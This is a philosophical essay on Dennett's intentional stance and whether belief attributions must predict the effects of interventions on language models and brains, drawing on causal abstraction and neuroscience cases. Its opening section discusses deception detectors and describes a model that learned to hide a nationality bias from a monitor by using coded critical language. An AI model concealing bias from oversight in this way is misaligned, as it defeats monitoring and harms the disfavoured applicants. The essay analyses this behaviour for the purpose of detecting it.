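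The word "deceiving" involves a causal claim. In the cases that concern them, an agent acts *because of* the effect the action will have on someone else's mind. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining gets it outside.

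One of their cases from machine learning is harder. Other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Saying that it wanted to get its bias past the monitor would predict the summaries well, but a model that had simply acquired a reflex would write the same ones. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if something changes. If the model was hiding its bias, it should stop hiding it once it believes the monitor is gone, whereas a reflex should persist.

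Even if the intentional stance predicts a model's behavior well in ordinary conditions, a developer can't infer from that what to expect from the model's internals. Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector can work on new cases only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. In the easiest case, a single feature is active every time. That feature might help produce the deception, or it might be a side product, as stress is when people lie. Interrogators can use stress to catch liars, although people can lie without it.

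A feature that is only a side product of lying can be good enough for detecting lies, but not for intervening to stop them. Suppose a developer ablates the feature in the hope of making the model honest. This may work if the feature was helping to produce the lies, but if it was only a side product, the model goes on lying and the developer has lost a way to detect it.

There may also be no such feature. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a table of stored answers, some of which an observer would call deceptive. The table's internal codes would have no pattern for a detector to learn. No one could build such a table (for GPT-3, it would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe), so they add a more realistic example from chess. A program often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece steps aside to open a line of attack for another. Its opponent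 can notice this and prepare for it. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. The statement "it likes discovered attacks" would then be accurate enough to help an opponent win, but it wouldn't identify a part that an engineer could remove.

### Dennett's centres of gravity

The chess program illustrates Dennett's own reply. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are abstract objects, rather like centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a good abstraction because people can use it to represent real forces, even though it isn't one of the object's parts. Dennett contrasts it with a bad abstraction, his own "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. He thinks beliefs are good abstractions. People who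 talk about beliefs are indirectly measuring how a brain disposes its owner to behave, and the beliefs are real as long as such talk predicts as well as it does.

If that is right, it is a mistake to look inside a model for the belief and try to push it. But it doesn't follow that the stance has nothing to predict about interventions, and the centre of gravity itself shows why. Take a light rod, ignore its own weight, and hang 3 kg at its left end and 1 kg at a point 4 m to the right. The distance of the centre of gravity from the left end is

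(3 × 0 + 1 × 4) / (3 + 1) = 1 m

and the rod balances on a pivot placed there. Now slide the smaller weight out to 8 m. The centre moves to 8/4 = 2 m, and the rod balances there instead. Someone could also leave both weights where they were and hang another 2 kg at the 4 m mark. That gives (4 + 8)/6 = 2 m, the same place. No one has touched the centre of gravity, but moving or adding mass moved it by an amount that anybody could have calculated, and the balance point followed.

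An abstraction can therefore support predictions about interventions, and a centre of gravity is useful partly because it does. Two different changes to the rod that put its centre of gravity in the same place had the same effect on balance. We could hold beliefs to the same standard. If two different edits to a model's activity both give it the belief that a program performs addition, the model should answer questions about the program in much the same way after either edit.

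No one has a formula for calculating a language model's beliefs from a list of activity values, so no one can repeat the calculation after an edit. Dennett describes a system for which something like this is possible. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours, and he imagines a vast pattern of cells that plays chess. Once observers have worked out which cells stand for which pieces and moves, they can predict the play by asking what a good player would do, without calculating each cell. He warns that stray debris might drift in and break the machine. But someone who knew the mapping could also deliberately alter the cells that record a rook's position and expect the machine to play as though the rook had moved. Othello-GPT's probes provided this kind of mapping for a much simpler game.

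Dennett's remarks about causation also support this view. Some readers of a draft thought he was denying that beliefs have causal powers. He rejects this reading in a footnote, saying that anyone who has found a predictive pattern has found a causal power, "testable by standard empirical methods of variable manipulation". He imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free, and changing what the sign means will affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. He comes very close to accepting steps 1 and 2.

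If the belief that lunch is free brings people in, it should do so whether they got it from a sign, a friend or an electrode. This counts against a defender who accepts only interventions that work through the senses, as Dennett's does. The defender can fairly reply that the electrode may not have produced the belief. Someone who repeats "free lunch" but walks past the door hasn't acquired it. But the defender could then excuse every failed prediction by saying that the intervention didn't produce the belief. To avoid that, the defender has to use one set of the person's answers to decide whether the belief is present, and then predict a different set.

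Dennett gives a test for when the defender has gone too far. Suppose Ella shoots herself and an interpreter insists that she didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. An interpretation that survives only by adding beliefs like this has failed. Dennett also allows that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to Ella, predict her equally well over the years, and disagree about whether she will kill herself, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. An interventionist can accept this but would ask whether the two interpretations still predict equally well after someone changes something in Ella's head. If one then predicts consistently better, they differed in a way that her ordinary behaviour hadn't shown.

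### The version that escapes

The intentional stance requires little of a system's insides, but that alone does not exempt it from answering for interventions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) classify Dennett as an interpretationist, someone who thinks that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational. They observe that neither this view nor the related view of dispositionalism, on which beliefs are dispositions to act, requires any particular internal structure. But both views concern how an agent would act across a range of possible circumstances, so someone who holds either must still say what a model would do if its beliefs were different, even if they say nothing about its parts.

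The point is clearest in a system that stores its goals in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs that keep written records of their observations and goals and use a language model to turn these into plans. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. Anyone who explains this by the inhabitant's desire to give a party should also expect the invitations to stop if somebody deletes that goal, and every trace of it, from the records.

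The argument does not apply to one version of the stance, the one Horgan and Woodward were criticising. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett treats adopting the stance as a practical decision, to be made "without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". Someone who holds only this view can treat the unaltered Sonnet *as if* it believed various things and see whether the predictions come true, without claiming anything about what causes its answers. Step 1, on which the rest of the argument depends, is then false of them.

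Those who treat the stance as purely predictive give up a good deal. They can't say that Sonnet answered 3 because it believed the program adds, only that treating it as a believer is a good way to guess the answer. They also give up Dennett's claims that a reliably predictable system is a believer in the fullest sense and that the patterns in its behaviour are causal powers. Dennett doesn't seem to want this version. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard the word "instrumentalism" as a tactical error and says he was always a sort of realist. For a developer, the loss is more practical. If a model starts lying, she can use the purely predictive stance to judge that she shouldn't trust its answers, but it gives her no reason to expect that any particular change inside the model will stop the lying.

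## The case that it depends on the intervention

Dennett imagined an intervention far more precise than anything Anthropic did to Sonnet. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he asks whether brains might store beliefs as sentences in a code of their own. Anyone who cracked such a code could presumably write in it as well as read it. So Dennett supposes that a "neurocryptographer", who can do any rewiring he likes, tries to give a man called Tom the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland.

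### An older brother in Cleveland

A friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

Tom may catch himself at this point, wonder what he was saying, and insist that he has no brother. Or he may say he doesn't know the name, deny knowing anything about the man, and announce, "I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland." Dennett thinks the rewiring has failed to produce a belief in either case. In the first, the supposed belief disappears as soon as Tom thinks about it. In the second, Tom has something like what Dennett calls an "assent-inducing tumor", which only makes him agree to a sentence.

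In a footnote, Dennett credits Joan Straumanis with another possibility, for which there was apparently some experimental evidence. Tom might unconsciously invent further beliefs that protect the new belief and his old ones from each other. Dennett retold the story with a neurosurgeon in a later video, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, and presented this outcome first. The patient says that the brother is named Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two kids.

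Only the patient with the story about Alfonso can plausibly be said to believe in the brother, and he now believes much more than the surgeon wrote. Dennett concludes that beliefs come in systems. A sentence can be written down on its own, but a man who believes he has an older brother in Ohio also believes that he has a relative there and that he isn't an only child. If he believes none of this, there is little reason to think he believes the sentence rather than merely says it. Tom's ignorance of the name doesn't by itself show that he lacks the belief, since people sometimes learn late in life of a brother they have never met. The stronger evidence is that Tom still calls himself an only child, which those people stop doing.

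It is unclear how many other beliefs must accompany a new one. Dennett suggests "indefinitely many", with a question mark, and he tolerates a little inconsistency in any believer. An operation could therefore leave Tom in a state that is partly a belief, with no fact about whether he has the belief.

Dennett concludes that to wire a belief into Tom, a surgeon would have to wire in many others with it. The operation would bypass Tom's senses and reasons as completely as any clamp does, yet Dennett would apparently accept the result as a belief if the surgeon wired in the others too. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket exemption for interventions.

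### From the surgery to a sorting rule

If a belief has to be attached to others, then installing one should have effects well beyond the sentence that expresses it. This gives a conditional prediction:

> If an intervention gives an agent the belief that p and leaves the rest of its reasoning working, then the agent will do what a rational agent with the same other beliefs and desires would do if it came to believe that p.

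We can't learn from the intentional stance whether a given operation makes the "if" clause true. The surgeon has to establish that, perhaps by asking Tom about his family. After that, the stance yields an ordinary prediction that can turn out wrong. If Tom needs somewhere to stay in Cleveland, he should think of asking his brother. If he books a hotel without ever thinking of that, the prediction has probably failed.

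The conditional also suggests how to sort interventions. Content-directed interventions fall within the scope of the stance, and the predictor has to say what will follow from the altered belief or desire. Damage, meaning a change that nobody can describe as altering a particular belief or desire, falls outside it, and the predictor should decline to predict rather than forecast that the agent will carry on as before. To apply this rule, the predictor needs to know what the experimenter did. On this view, a forecast made for the ordinary Sonnet shouldn't be tested on a clamped one.

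Steering the same feature can be a content-directed intervention or plain damage, depending on the strength. Clamping the addition feature at five times its maximum gave Sonnet something that worked like a false belief about the program. Clamping features at around a hundred times their maximum typically made its output incoherent, which leaves an interpreter no belief to attribute. The change from intervention to damage happens somewhere between these strengths, and there is no reason to expect it at the same strength for every feature.

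Golden Gate Claude is harder to classify. Dennett's surgeon wrote a whole sentence, whereas the researchers amplified a topic, and a predictor can't infer from a topic alone what the model will believe about it or want from it. Addition is also only a topic, but Sonnet had to work out what a program did, and "addition" could answer that question. "The Golden Gate Bridge" could likewise answer a question about what Sonnet is, but not one about how to spend ten dollars. Someone who holds the conditional view should probably treat the bridge clamp as out of scope until somebody proposes a belief or desire that predicts answers nobody has yet seen. Later experiments that have tried to install more definite beliefs in models are better tests.

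### Two routes to one answer

Researchers who study causation call a mathematical version of this rule causal abstraction. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) introduce it by asking when a model of human behaviour based on beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of one based on neurons firing, which is nearly the question at issue here.

Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. A translation τ (tau) turns each state of L into a state of H, for instance by turning a pattern of activity into a belief. A second translation, ω (omega), turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. An experimenter who makes some change i can then reach a description of the outcome by two routes. One is to make the change in L, let L run, and translate the result. The other is to translate the change first and then use H to predict what happens. H is faithful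 to L if both routes always end in the same place:

τ(result of i in L) = result of ω(i) in H, for every permitted i

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave an early version of this definition and illustrated how a model can fail it. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials contradicted one another. In the paper's account, one kind of cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it. If one diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL, a model that contains only total cholesterol predicts the same effect for both, even though the first diet raises the risk and the second lowers it. A belief-desire attribution can be too coarse in the same way. If two different edits both count as "making the model think about the bridge" but have different effects, the description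 has left out something that matters.

The word "permitted" in the definition corresponds to the scope of the stance. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups, in which a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A simpler model keeps only each group's total and who won. It works well if the only permitted interventions are on the advertisements. But suppose someone intervenes to make voter 3 vote yes. Her group's total may go up by one, or it may stay the same because she was going to vote yes anyway, so it isn't clear which change to the totals corresponds to this intervention. The simpler model still does what it should for the interventions it covers, so this isn't a defect. Rubenstein and colleagues say that the match between models in their own examples would break down if they allowed a larger set of interventions.

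*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to methods researchers use on neural networks, including activation steering. It allows the translations to be partial, which means that some low-level changes can have no high-level counterpart. The two routes have to agree only for changes that have one. The conditional view of the intentional stance has the same form, with L as the network and H as the agent with beliefs and desires.

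### A robot with an umbrella

An invented example shows how this works. A robot wants to keep itself and the laundry dry. One internal unit responds to dark clouds and another to falling air pressure, and each stays between 0 and 1 in any weather. Two later parts of the robot read the sum of the units. If the sum is above 1 and no higher than 2, one part takes the umbrella and the other brings in the laundry. If it is from 0 to 1, neither does anything. Nobody designed these parts for a sum above 2, and when they get one, the umbrella arm jerks open and shut while the laundry stays where it is.

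The translation also uses the sum. Above 1 and up to 2, the robot believes that it will rain, and from 0 to 1, it believes that the day will stay dry. Any other sum corresponds to no belief about the weather at all. (Geiger and colleagues suggest that a special symbol, ⊥, can stand for such cases.)

On a dry morning the units stand at 0.2 and 0.3, and an experimenter tries four changes.

| Units | Sum | Belief | Prediction from the belief | What the robot does |
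|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3 (no change) | 0.5 | Dry | Leaves umbrella and washing | Leaves both |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7 | Dry | Leaves umbrella and washing | Leaves both |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 | Rain | Takes umbrella, brings in washing | Does both |
| 1.5, 0.2 | 1.7 | Rain | Takes umbrella, brings in washing | Does both |
| 9, 0.6 | 9.6 | None | No prediction | Jerks the umbrella open and shut |

Setting the units to 0.9 and 0.6 flips the robot's belief, and what it does with the umbrella and the washing changes to match. The smaller change, to 0.4 and 0.3, alters its internal activity but not its belief, so the stance predicts that its behavior won't change, which is also a real prediction. Setting the first unit to 9 makes the arm jerk, but the translation gives no belief for that state, so the stance gives no prediction about the arm.

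The row with 1.5 and 0.2 shows how this view differs from the narrower exemption considered earlier, which would exclude any change that pushes a feature past its highest observed value. No weather could put the first unit at 1.5, yet the robot's state still translates into a belief in rain, and the robot acts accordingly. The addition clamp was a similar case. On the conditional view, whether the test is fair depends on whether the state has a translation, and an unusually high value is at most a sign that it may not.

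The experimenter could also leave both units alone and drive the umbrella arm's motor directly. The robot would then take its umbrella but leave the washing on the line, much as Tom repeats his sentence while calling himself an only child. The robot would show one usual effect of believing that it will rain without the others, and its units would still represent the coming day as dry.

In this example the two routes agree because the translation and the robot's parts rely on the same sum. For a real network, someone has to find the translation, and critics can object to how a defender uses it and to how much freedom there is in choosing it.

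### Sorting after the result

A defender could classify a clamp as damage whenever the forecast fails and as content-directed whenever the forecast succeeds, which brings back the worry about excuses made after the fact. Dennett's story rather lends itself to such sorting, because he looks at what Tom says before deciding whether the surgeon gave him a belief. The formal theory can look just as suspicious, because its set of allowed interventions makes it possible to keep only those "that can actually be abstracted" (*Approximate Causal Abstraction*, 2019).

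Beckers and Halpern show that unrelated models can match if the permitted interventions are restricted too far. They take two unrelated models, fix the starting conditions of each, and permit only the intervention of doing nothing. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other under the definition from Rubenstein and colleagues. A defender of the intentional stance can preserve a perfect match in the same way, by excluding each intervention for which the prediction fails, but every exclusion makes the match less informative about the system.

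Their remedy is to use the translation of states to determine which interventions have a high-level counterpart. For a change that fixes some of the low-level variables, they list every low-level state compatible with it and translate the whole list. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with fixing certain high-level variables, the change corresponds to that high-level intervention. Otherwise it has no counterpart. Nobody has to run the system to check this. Similarly, anyone who knew the robot's rule about sums could sort every row of the table before switching the robot on.

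Some discretion remains. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If the velocity and height stay the same, doubling the mass doubles both energies. But specifying only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the velocity and height could be anything. The translation therefore maps the change in mass to no intervention, and the high-level model wrongly implies that the energies stay the same. Beckers and Halpern restore the match by disallowing interventions on the mass alone.

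That looks like the manoeuvre the critic complained of, since a failed match prompted the exclusion. I think it is acceptable here because the new rule is general and has a reason behind it. It excludes every change to mass alone, including any for which the match would have held, because mass by itself doesn't determine either energy. A defender of the intentional stance could revise the sorting after a failure on the same terms, but would have to state the revised rule in advance and test it on new interventions, because the failure that prompted the revision can't also count as evidence for it.

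### Translations that match anything

Sorting by translation is no help if the translation can be anything at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be as complicated as anyone likes, any algorithm matches any neural network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always leave the network in different states, at every layer.
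- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- Someone can divide up the network's units in an order that fits the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The first four are fairly mild for a language model. The proof concerns interventions in which an experimenter runs the network on one input and replaces part of its translated activity with the corresponding part from a run on another input. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm, and the network and algorithm match if their outputs agree.

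Roughly, the result holds because a complicated enough translation can do the computation that the network is supposed to do. If every input leaves its own trace, the translation can identify the input from that trace, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a state that makes the network do the same.

Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". Their algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names appear. They trained a flexible translation between this algorithm and untrained language models with random weights. After the swaps, the models' outputs agreed with the algorithm's 100 per cent of the time.

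If a match is this easy to find, someone might well match an untrained network to a model of Tom and his brother, and agreement between the two routes would be no evidence that anything in the network had beliefs. This objection is serious for the conditional view, which relies on that agreement.

One reply is to restrict the translation. Sutter and colleagues say their result does not apply if the translation has to be linear, which in their experiments means it can rotate or reflect the space of activity but can't bend it. In the largest model they studied, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and they improved roughly as the model learned the task. Steering, clamping and ablation all use straight directions in a model's activity, so the experiments in this dispute mostly fit the restriction already. But using it means assuming that models encode the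 relevant information linearly, and there is good evidence that they encode some information in other ways. A linear translation also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task unaided, so it may have supplied part of the answer too. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case whether the assumption is reasonable.

The other reply is to test the translation on new cases. The theorem establishes that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues compare this translation to an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. This supports the conditional view, but it comes from one additional experiment on one task, and their translations did carry over to held-out examples in the main experiments.

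Dennett set a similar condition for reading beliefs in the brain. He wrote that claiming each belief is there but in a different language is "an oblique way of asserting that there is no brain writing". He required a grammar, so that an investigator who had worked out the code from beliefs a person openly showed could also read beliefs the person kept hidden. A translation that works for Juana and Kristi but fails for new names doesn't meet that condition, even if it is perfect on the familiar ones.

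## What folk psychology predicts about injured and stimulated brains

Folk psychology is useless for working out what a patient will lose when we know only which part of the brain is damaged. But once we know what the patient has lost, in terms of memory, belief or desire, it is often rather good at predicting what the patient will do. This distinction matters for the exemption for interventions, which owes much of its appeal to the comparison with brain lesions, about which folk psychology supposedly makes no predictions.

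### The man who couldn't find the lawnmower

In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., to stop his epileptic convulsions. He removed large sections of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, and some surrounding tissue. As Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) recount in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Molaison lost the ability to form new memories and could not recall events from the years before the operation.

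Nobody could have worked this out from folk psychology, which has nothing to do with the hippocampus. But brain scientists were not much better able to predict it. The psychologist Karl Lashley had damaged various parts of rats' cortex, tested the rats in mazes, and concluded that memories were spread throughout the cortex. The one hint to the contrary came when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of epileptic patients, and 8 per cent of them reported vivid memories. Researchers learned how much memory depends on the hippocampus largely by observing Molaison.

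Once researchers could describe Molaison's memory deficit, anyone could use the description to predict his behaviour. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he mowed the lawn regularly and well, but that his mother had to tell him where the mower was, even if he had used it the day before. A neighbour who knew about his memory could have predicted that he would need to be told, because he wanted to cut the grass and knew how, but did not know where the mower was. The operation changed the information he could reason from, but he still reasoned much as other people do.

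The description could also mislead. Milner later had Molaison trace a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before. A neighbour who believed he could learn nothing new would have predicted no improvement. But the neighbour could easily correct that description, because people already distinguish knowing how to do something from remembering having learned it.

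### When the mental description misleads

Other patients' deficits are just as easy to describe in mental terms, but their behavior is harder to predict from the description.

Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke deny that anything is wrong, a condition called anosognosia. In *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010) retell an exchange published by the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran. A doctor asked a paralysed patient to clap. The patient, who had just said "Of course I can clap", moved the right hand as if it were meeting an imaginary left one. When the doctor asked whether the patient was clapping, the patient said yes.

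If we say the patient believes both hands work, we can predict the confident first answer and the attempt to clap, but not the last answer. Dennett's rule is that people believe the relevant truths their experience makes available, so the failed attempt should have ended the belief. Other patients do notice a failure but explain it away, saying they are tired or don't feel like moving.

A mechanistic explanation does better here. The brain normally compares the sensations it expects from a movement with those that arrive. Carota and colleagues report a common suggestion that the damage destroys this comparison, so patients know what they meant to do but can't tell that it isn't happening. If so, we would expect the belief to survive a failed attempt to move. It is less clear why the patient doesn't look or believe the doctor.

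In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a husband or wife. Folk psychology predicts that someone who believes this will be alarmed, call the police and search for the missing person. Some patients do become frightened or violent, but others go on living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find the real person. One leading explanation is that patients still recognise the face but no longer have the emotional response that normally comes with it. This helps explain their suspicion, but not why they reject every more likely explanation for a familiar face feeling wrong.

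Split-brain patients cause a different difficulty, because it is unclear whether to attribute beliefs to the whole patient or to each hemisphere. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, and afterwards usually only the left hemisphere can speak. The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga described flashing the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when Gazzaniga asked why, mentioned going to get a Coke. Anyone who believed this would think the patient would have stayed put if there had been a Coke on the table. That is probably wrong, since the patient got up because of the instruction. An observer who knows about the surgery can do better by attributing different knowledge to each hemisphere. She can then predict that the patient will obey the next instruction flashed to the right hemisphere and make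 up a reason for doing so, though she can't predict which reason. But she no longer treats the patient as a single agent with one set of beliefs, as people normally do when they take the intentional stance.

In anarchic hand syndrome, which Gilron, Simon and Mukamel describe in *Neural correlates of intention*, one of the patient's hands carries out purposeful actions that don't suit the situation. The patient denies intending these actions and often uses the other hand to restrain it. The patient's stated wishes predict the restraining hand's movements well but don't predict the anarchic hand's.

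Philosophers of psychiatry also disagree about what to do when ordinary reasoning stops working. In *A Reconciliation for the Future of Psychiatry*, Hutto (2016) attributes to the philosopher George Graham the view that having a mind essentially involves being rational, so we have to switch to non-mental explanations where rationality is missing. Graham says that non-mental causes "gum up" the rational works, and he thinks they can do this even when every brain mechanism involved is working as it should. That fits Golden Gate Claude well, since nothing in the model was broken. Hutto thinks folk psychology is incomplete because it doesn't cover much of what there is to explain about minds, including how perceiving and acting interact.

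However, we rarely need to abandon folk psychology completely to explain a patient's behavior. The patient who couldn't clap understood the question, wanted to oblige the doctor and tried to. Folk psychology accounts for all of this and fails only in predicting that the evidence would change the patient's mind.

### Wishes from an electrode

Brain stimulation is closer to steering than a lesion is, because it adds activity instead of removing tissue. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues applied electrical current to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery (*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, 2009). According to Jarrett's *In search of the conscious will* (2009), they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three patients and the premotor cortex, further forward, in the other four.

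Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. When the researchers raised the current, the patients believed they had made these movements, although sensors detected no muscle activity.

These changes look like a new desire and, at the higher current, a new false belief. Yong (2009) reports in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* that the patients described them that way without prompting, using words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to". One man felt a desire to lick his lips at a low current. At a higher one he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" We would expect that question from a man who believes he has spoken and can't remember the words.

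The desire is harder to assess. Under Horgan and Woodward's schema, a patient who wants to move his hand, believes he can and has no stronger desire against it should move it, other things being equal. None of these patients moved. People in the middle of brain surgery have good reason to keep still, so perhaps their desire to do so was stronger, but that is a guess made after the result. *Free will debates*, a commentary on such experiments, adds that nobody tested whether the patients could tell an induced intention from one of their own. If they could, the current may have produced something that only resembled wanting to move, much as Dennett's imagined surgeon could make Tom assent to a sentence without believing it.

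An earlier experiment seems to fit the schema better. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing voluntary movements, in 13 patients with epilepsy. As Gilron and colleagues describe it, some patients felt an urge to move, and a stronger current in the same place commonly produced a matching movement. One patient felt an urge to lift the right elbow, and with more current the right arm moved away from the body. An observer who asked about the urge could often have predicted the movement. But the urge may not have caused the movement, since the stronger current may have moved the arm directly. Yong notes that Fried's patients, unlike Desmurget's, felt that these urges went beyond their own will.

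Premotor stimulation had almost the opposite effect to parietal stimulation. Desmurget and colleagues saw patients move their mouths and limbs and then firmly deny having moved. One man flexed his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. No new desire explains the movement, so nobody could have predicted it by asking what he wanted. But anyone who knew he was unaware of the movement could have predicted his answer.

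*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* describes a related experiment in which patients performed a hand task during surgery and reported how they were doing. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, and the patients didn't realise it had stopped. Stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, also stopped the hand but didn't have this effect on awareness. Someone who knows that a patient still believes the hand is moving can predict the patient's report, but she needs knowledge of the brain to predict which site will leave the patient with that belief.

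### Mice afraid of the wrong room

In these experiments on people, researchers learned what the patients wanted or believed by asking them. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) instead chose the content of a memory in advance and then tested for it.

The researchers used mice with a genetic modification that labelled brain cells active during a chosen period. A drug in the food prevented labelling. The researchers withdrew the drug, let each mouse explore a harmless room, A, and then put the mouse back on the drug. The cells in the dentate gyrus (part of the hippocampus) that had been active in room A now contained a protein that made them fire under blue light. The next day the researchers put the mouse in a different room, B, and shocked its feet while shining blue light on the cells labelled in room A.

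The researchers reasoned that if the light brought back the memory of room A, the mice should later freeze in A, where nobody had ever shocked them, but not in a third room, C. As predicted, eight mice with the light-sensitive protein froze much more in A than they had before, but not in C. Six control mice without the protein showed no such increase. In a second experiment, the mice had also visited C before the shocks, and again they froze only in A. A control group with the protein but no light during the shocks didn't freeze in A. When the researchers labelled the cells active in room C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A.

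We would naturally describe such a mouse as believing that room A is dangerous. An animal with that belief should not only freeze in the room but also avoid it if it can. So the researchers repeated the procedure with a box that had two chambers, and labelled the cells active in one of them. After the shocks, again given somewhere else, the mice strongly preferred the other chamber. A reflex that linked a place only to freezing would not have led them to avoid it.

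This is probably the best case in the animal evidence for predicting from an installed belief, but the belief didn't predict everything. The mice froze less in room B, where they really had received shocks, than control mice did. Someone could explain this afterwards by saying that a mouse thinking about A notices B less, but a theory of conditioning in which two signals compete to become associated with the shock already implied a similar result. The procedure also failed completely when the researchers labelled cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, so someone who knew only that they meant to install the same belief would have predicted wrongly.

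The method of stimulation matters as well as its location. An earlier team had used a drug to reactivate labelled cells across the whole forebrain for much longer. Their mice froze only when the researchers placed them in B and used the drug to reactivate the cells from A at the same time, not in A or B alone. One could describe this as a belief that shocks come in a place that is both rooms. That description fits what the mice had gone through fairly well, but few people would have predicted the behaviour.

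"Belief" may also be too strong a word for what the mice acquired. In their 2014 review, Ramirez and colleagues say it is unclear how this relates to false memories in people. They leave open whether the mice had anything like a memory of an event, or only an association between a place and a shock. An association would explain both the freezing and the avoidance. Still, a later experiment suggests that reactivated memories can affect what mice want as well as what they fear. In *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear*, Grella, Fortin and colleagues (2022) labelled cells that were active during a pleasant experience. Reactivating those cells while the mice recalled a frightening experience reduced their fear. The mice would also perform a task to have the pleasant memory reactivated, as anyone who thought they enjoyed the stimulation should have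 expected.

### Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", a patient who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes that continuously stimulated his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within about six months, his symptom score on a standard scale fell from 33, which counts as extremely severe, to 8.

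He had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he preferred. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost only to Johnny Cash. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, and walked up and down the room to the songs, feeling like the hero of a film.

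We can easily describe this as a new desire, and ordinary reasoning from that description works well. A man who has come to love Johnny Cash's music will buy his records, play them, and be able to say what he likes about them, in this case the low, raw voice and the rhythm. A predictor would be less likely to foresee that the songs would never bore him, even after years of playing little else. She would certainly not foresee that when the stimulator's battery ran down, he would ignore Johnny Cash and return to his old favourites until the stimulation resumed.

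Nobody could have predicted Johnny Cash from "stimulate the nucleus accumbens" by any method, and the evidence for a link comes from one patient. The delay of half a year leaves room for coincidence. The changes with the battery are better evidence that the stimulation was the cause, but they happened by accident, not in a planned trial where neither he nor his doctors knew whether the current was on.

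It is also uncertain what the current changed. Mantione and colleagues reject the idea that the music was a new obsession, because he enjoyed it and felt no anxiety beforehand or discomfort when he couldn't listen. They conclude that the nucleus accumbens helps to make music rewarding, and that the stimulation may have changed his taste by acting on wider brain networks. But they also raise the possibility that the treatment made him more confident (he had begun calling himself "Mr. B. II") and that the songs suited his new self-image. In that case the electrodes would have changed his mood, and he would have come to love Johnny Cash for a fairly ordinary reason. His old taste returned quickly, though, which is hard to explain this way unless his confidence faded just as quickly.

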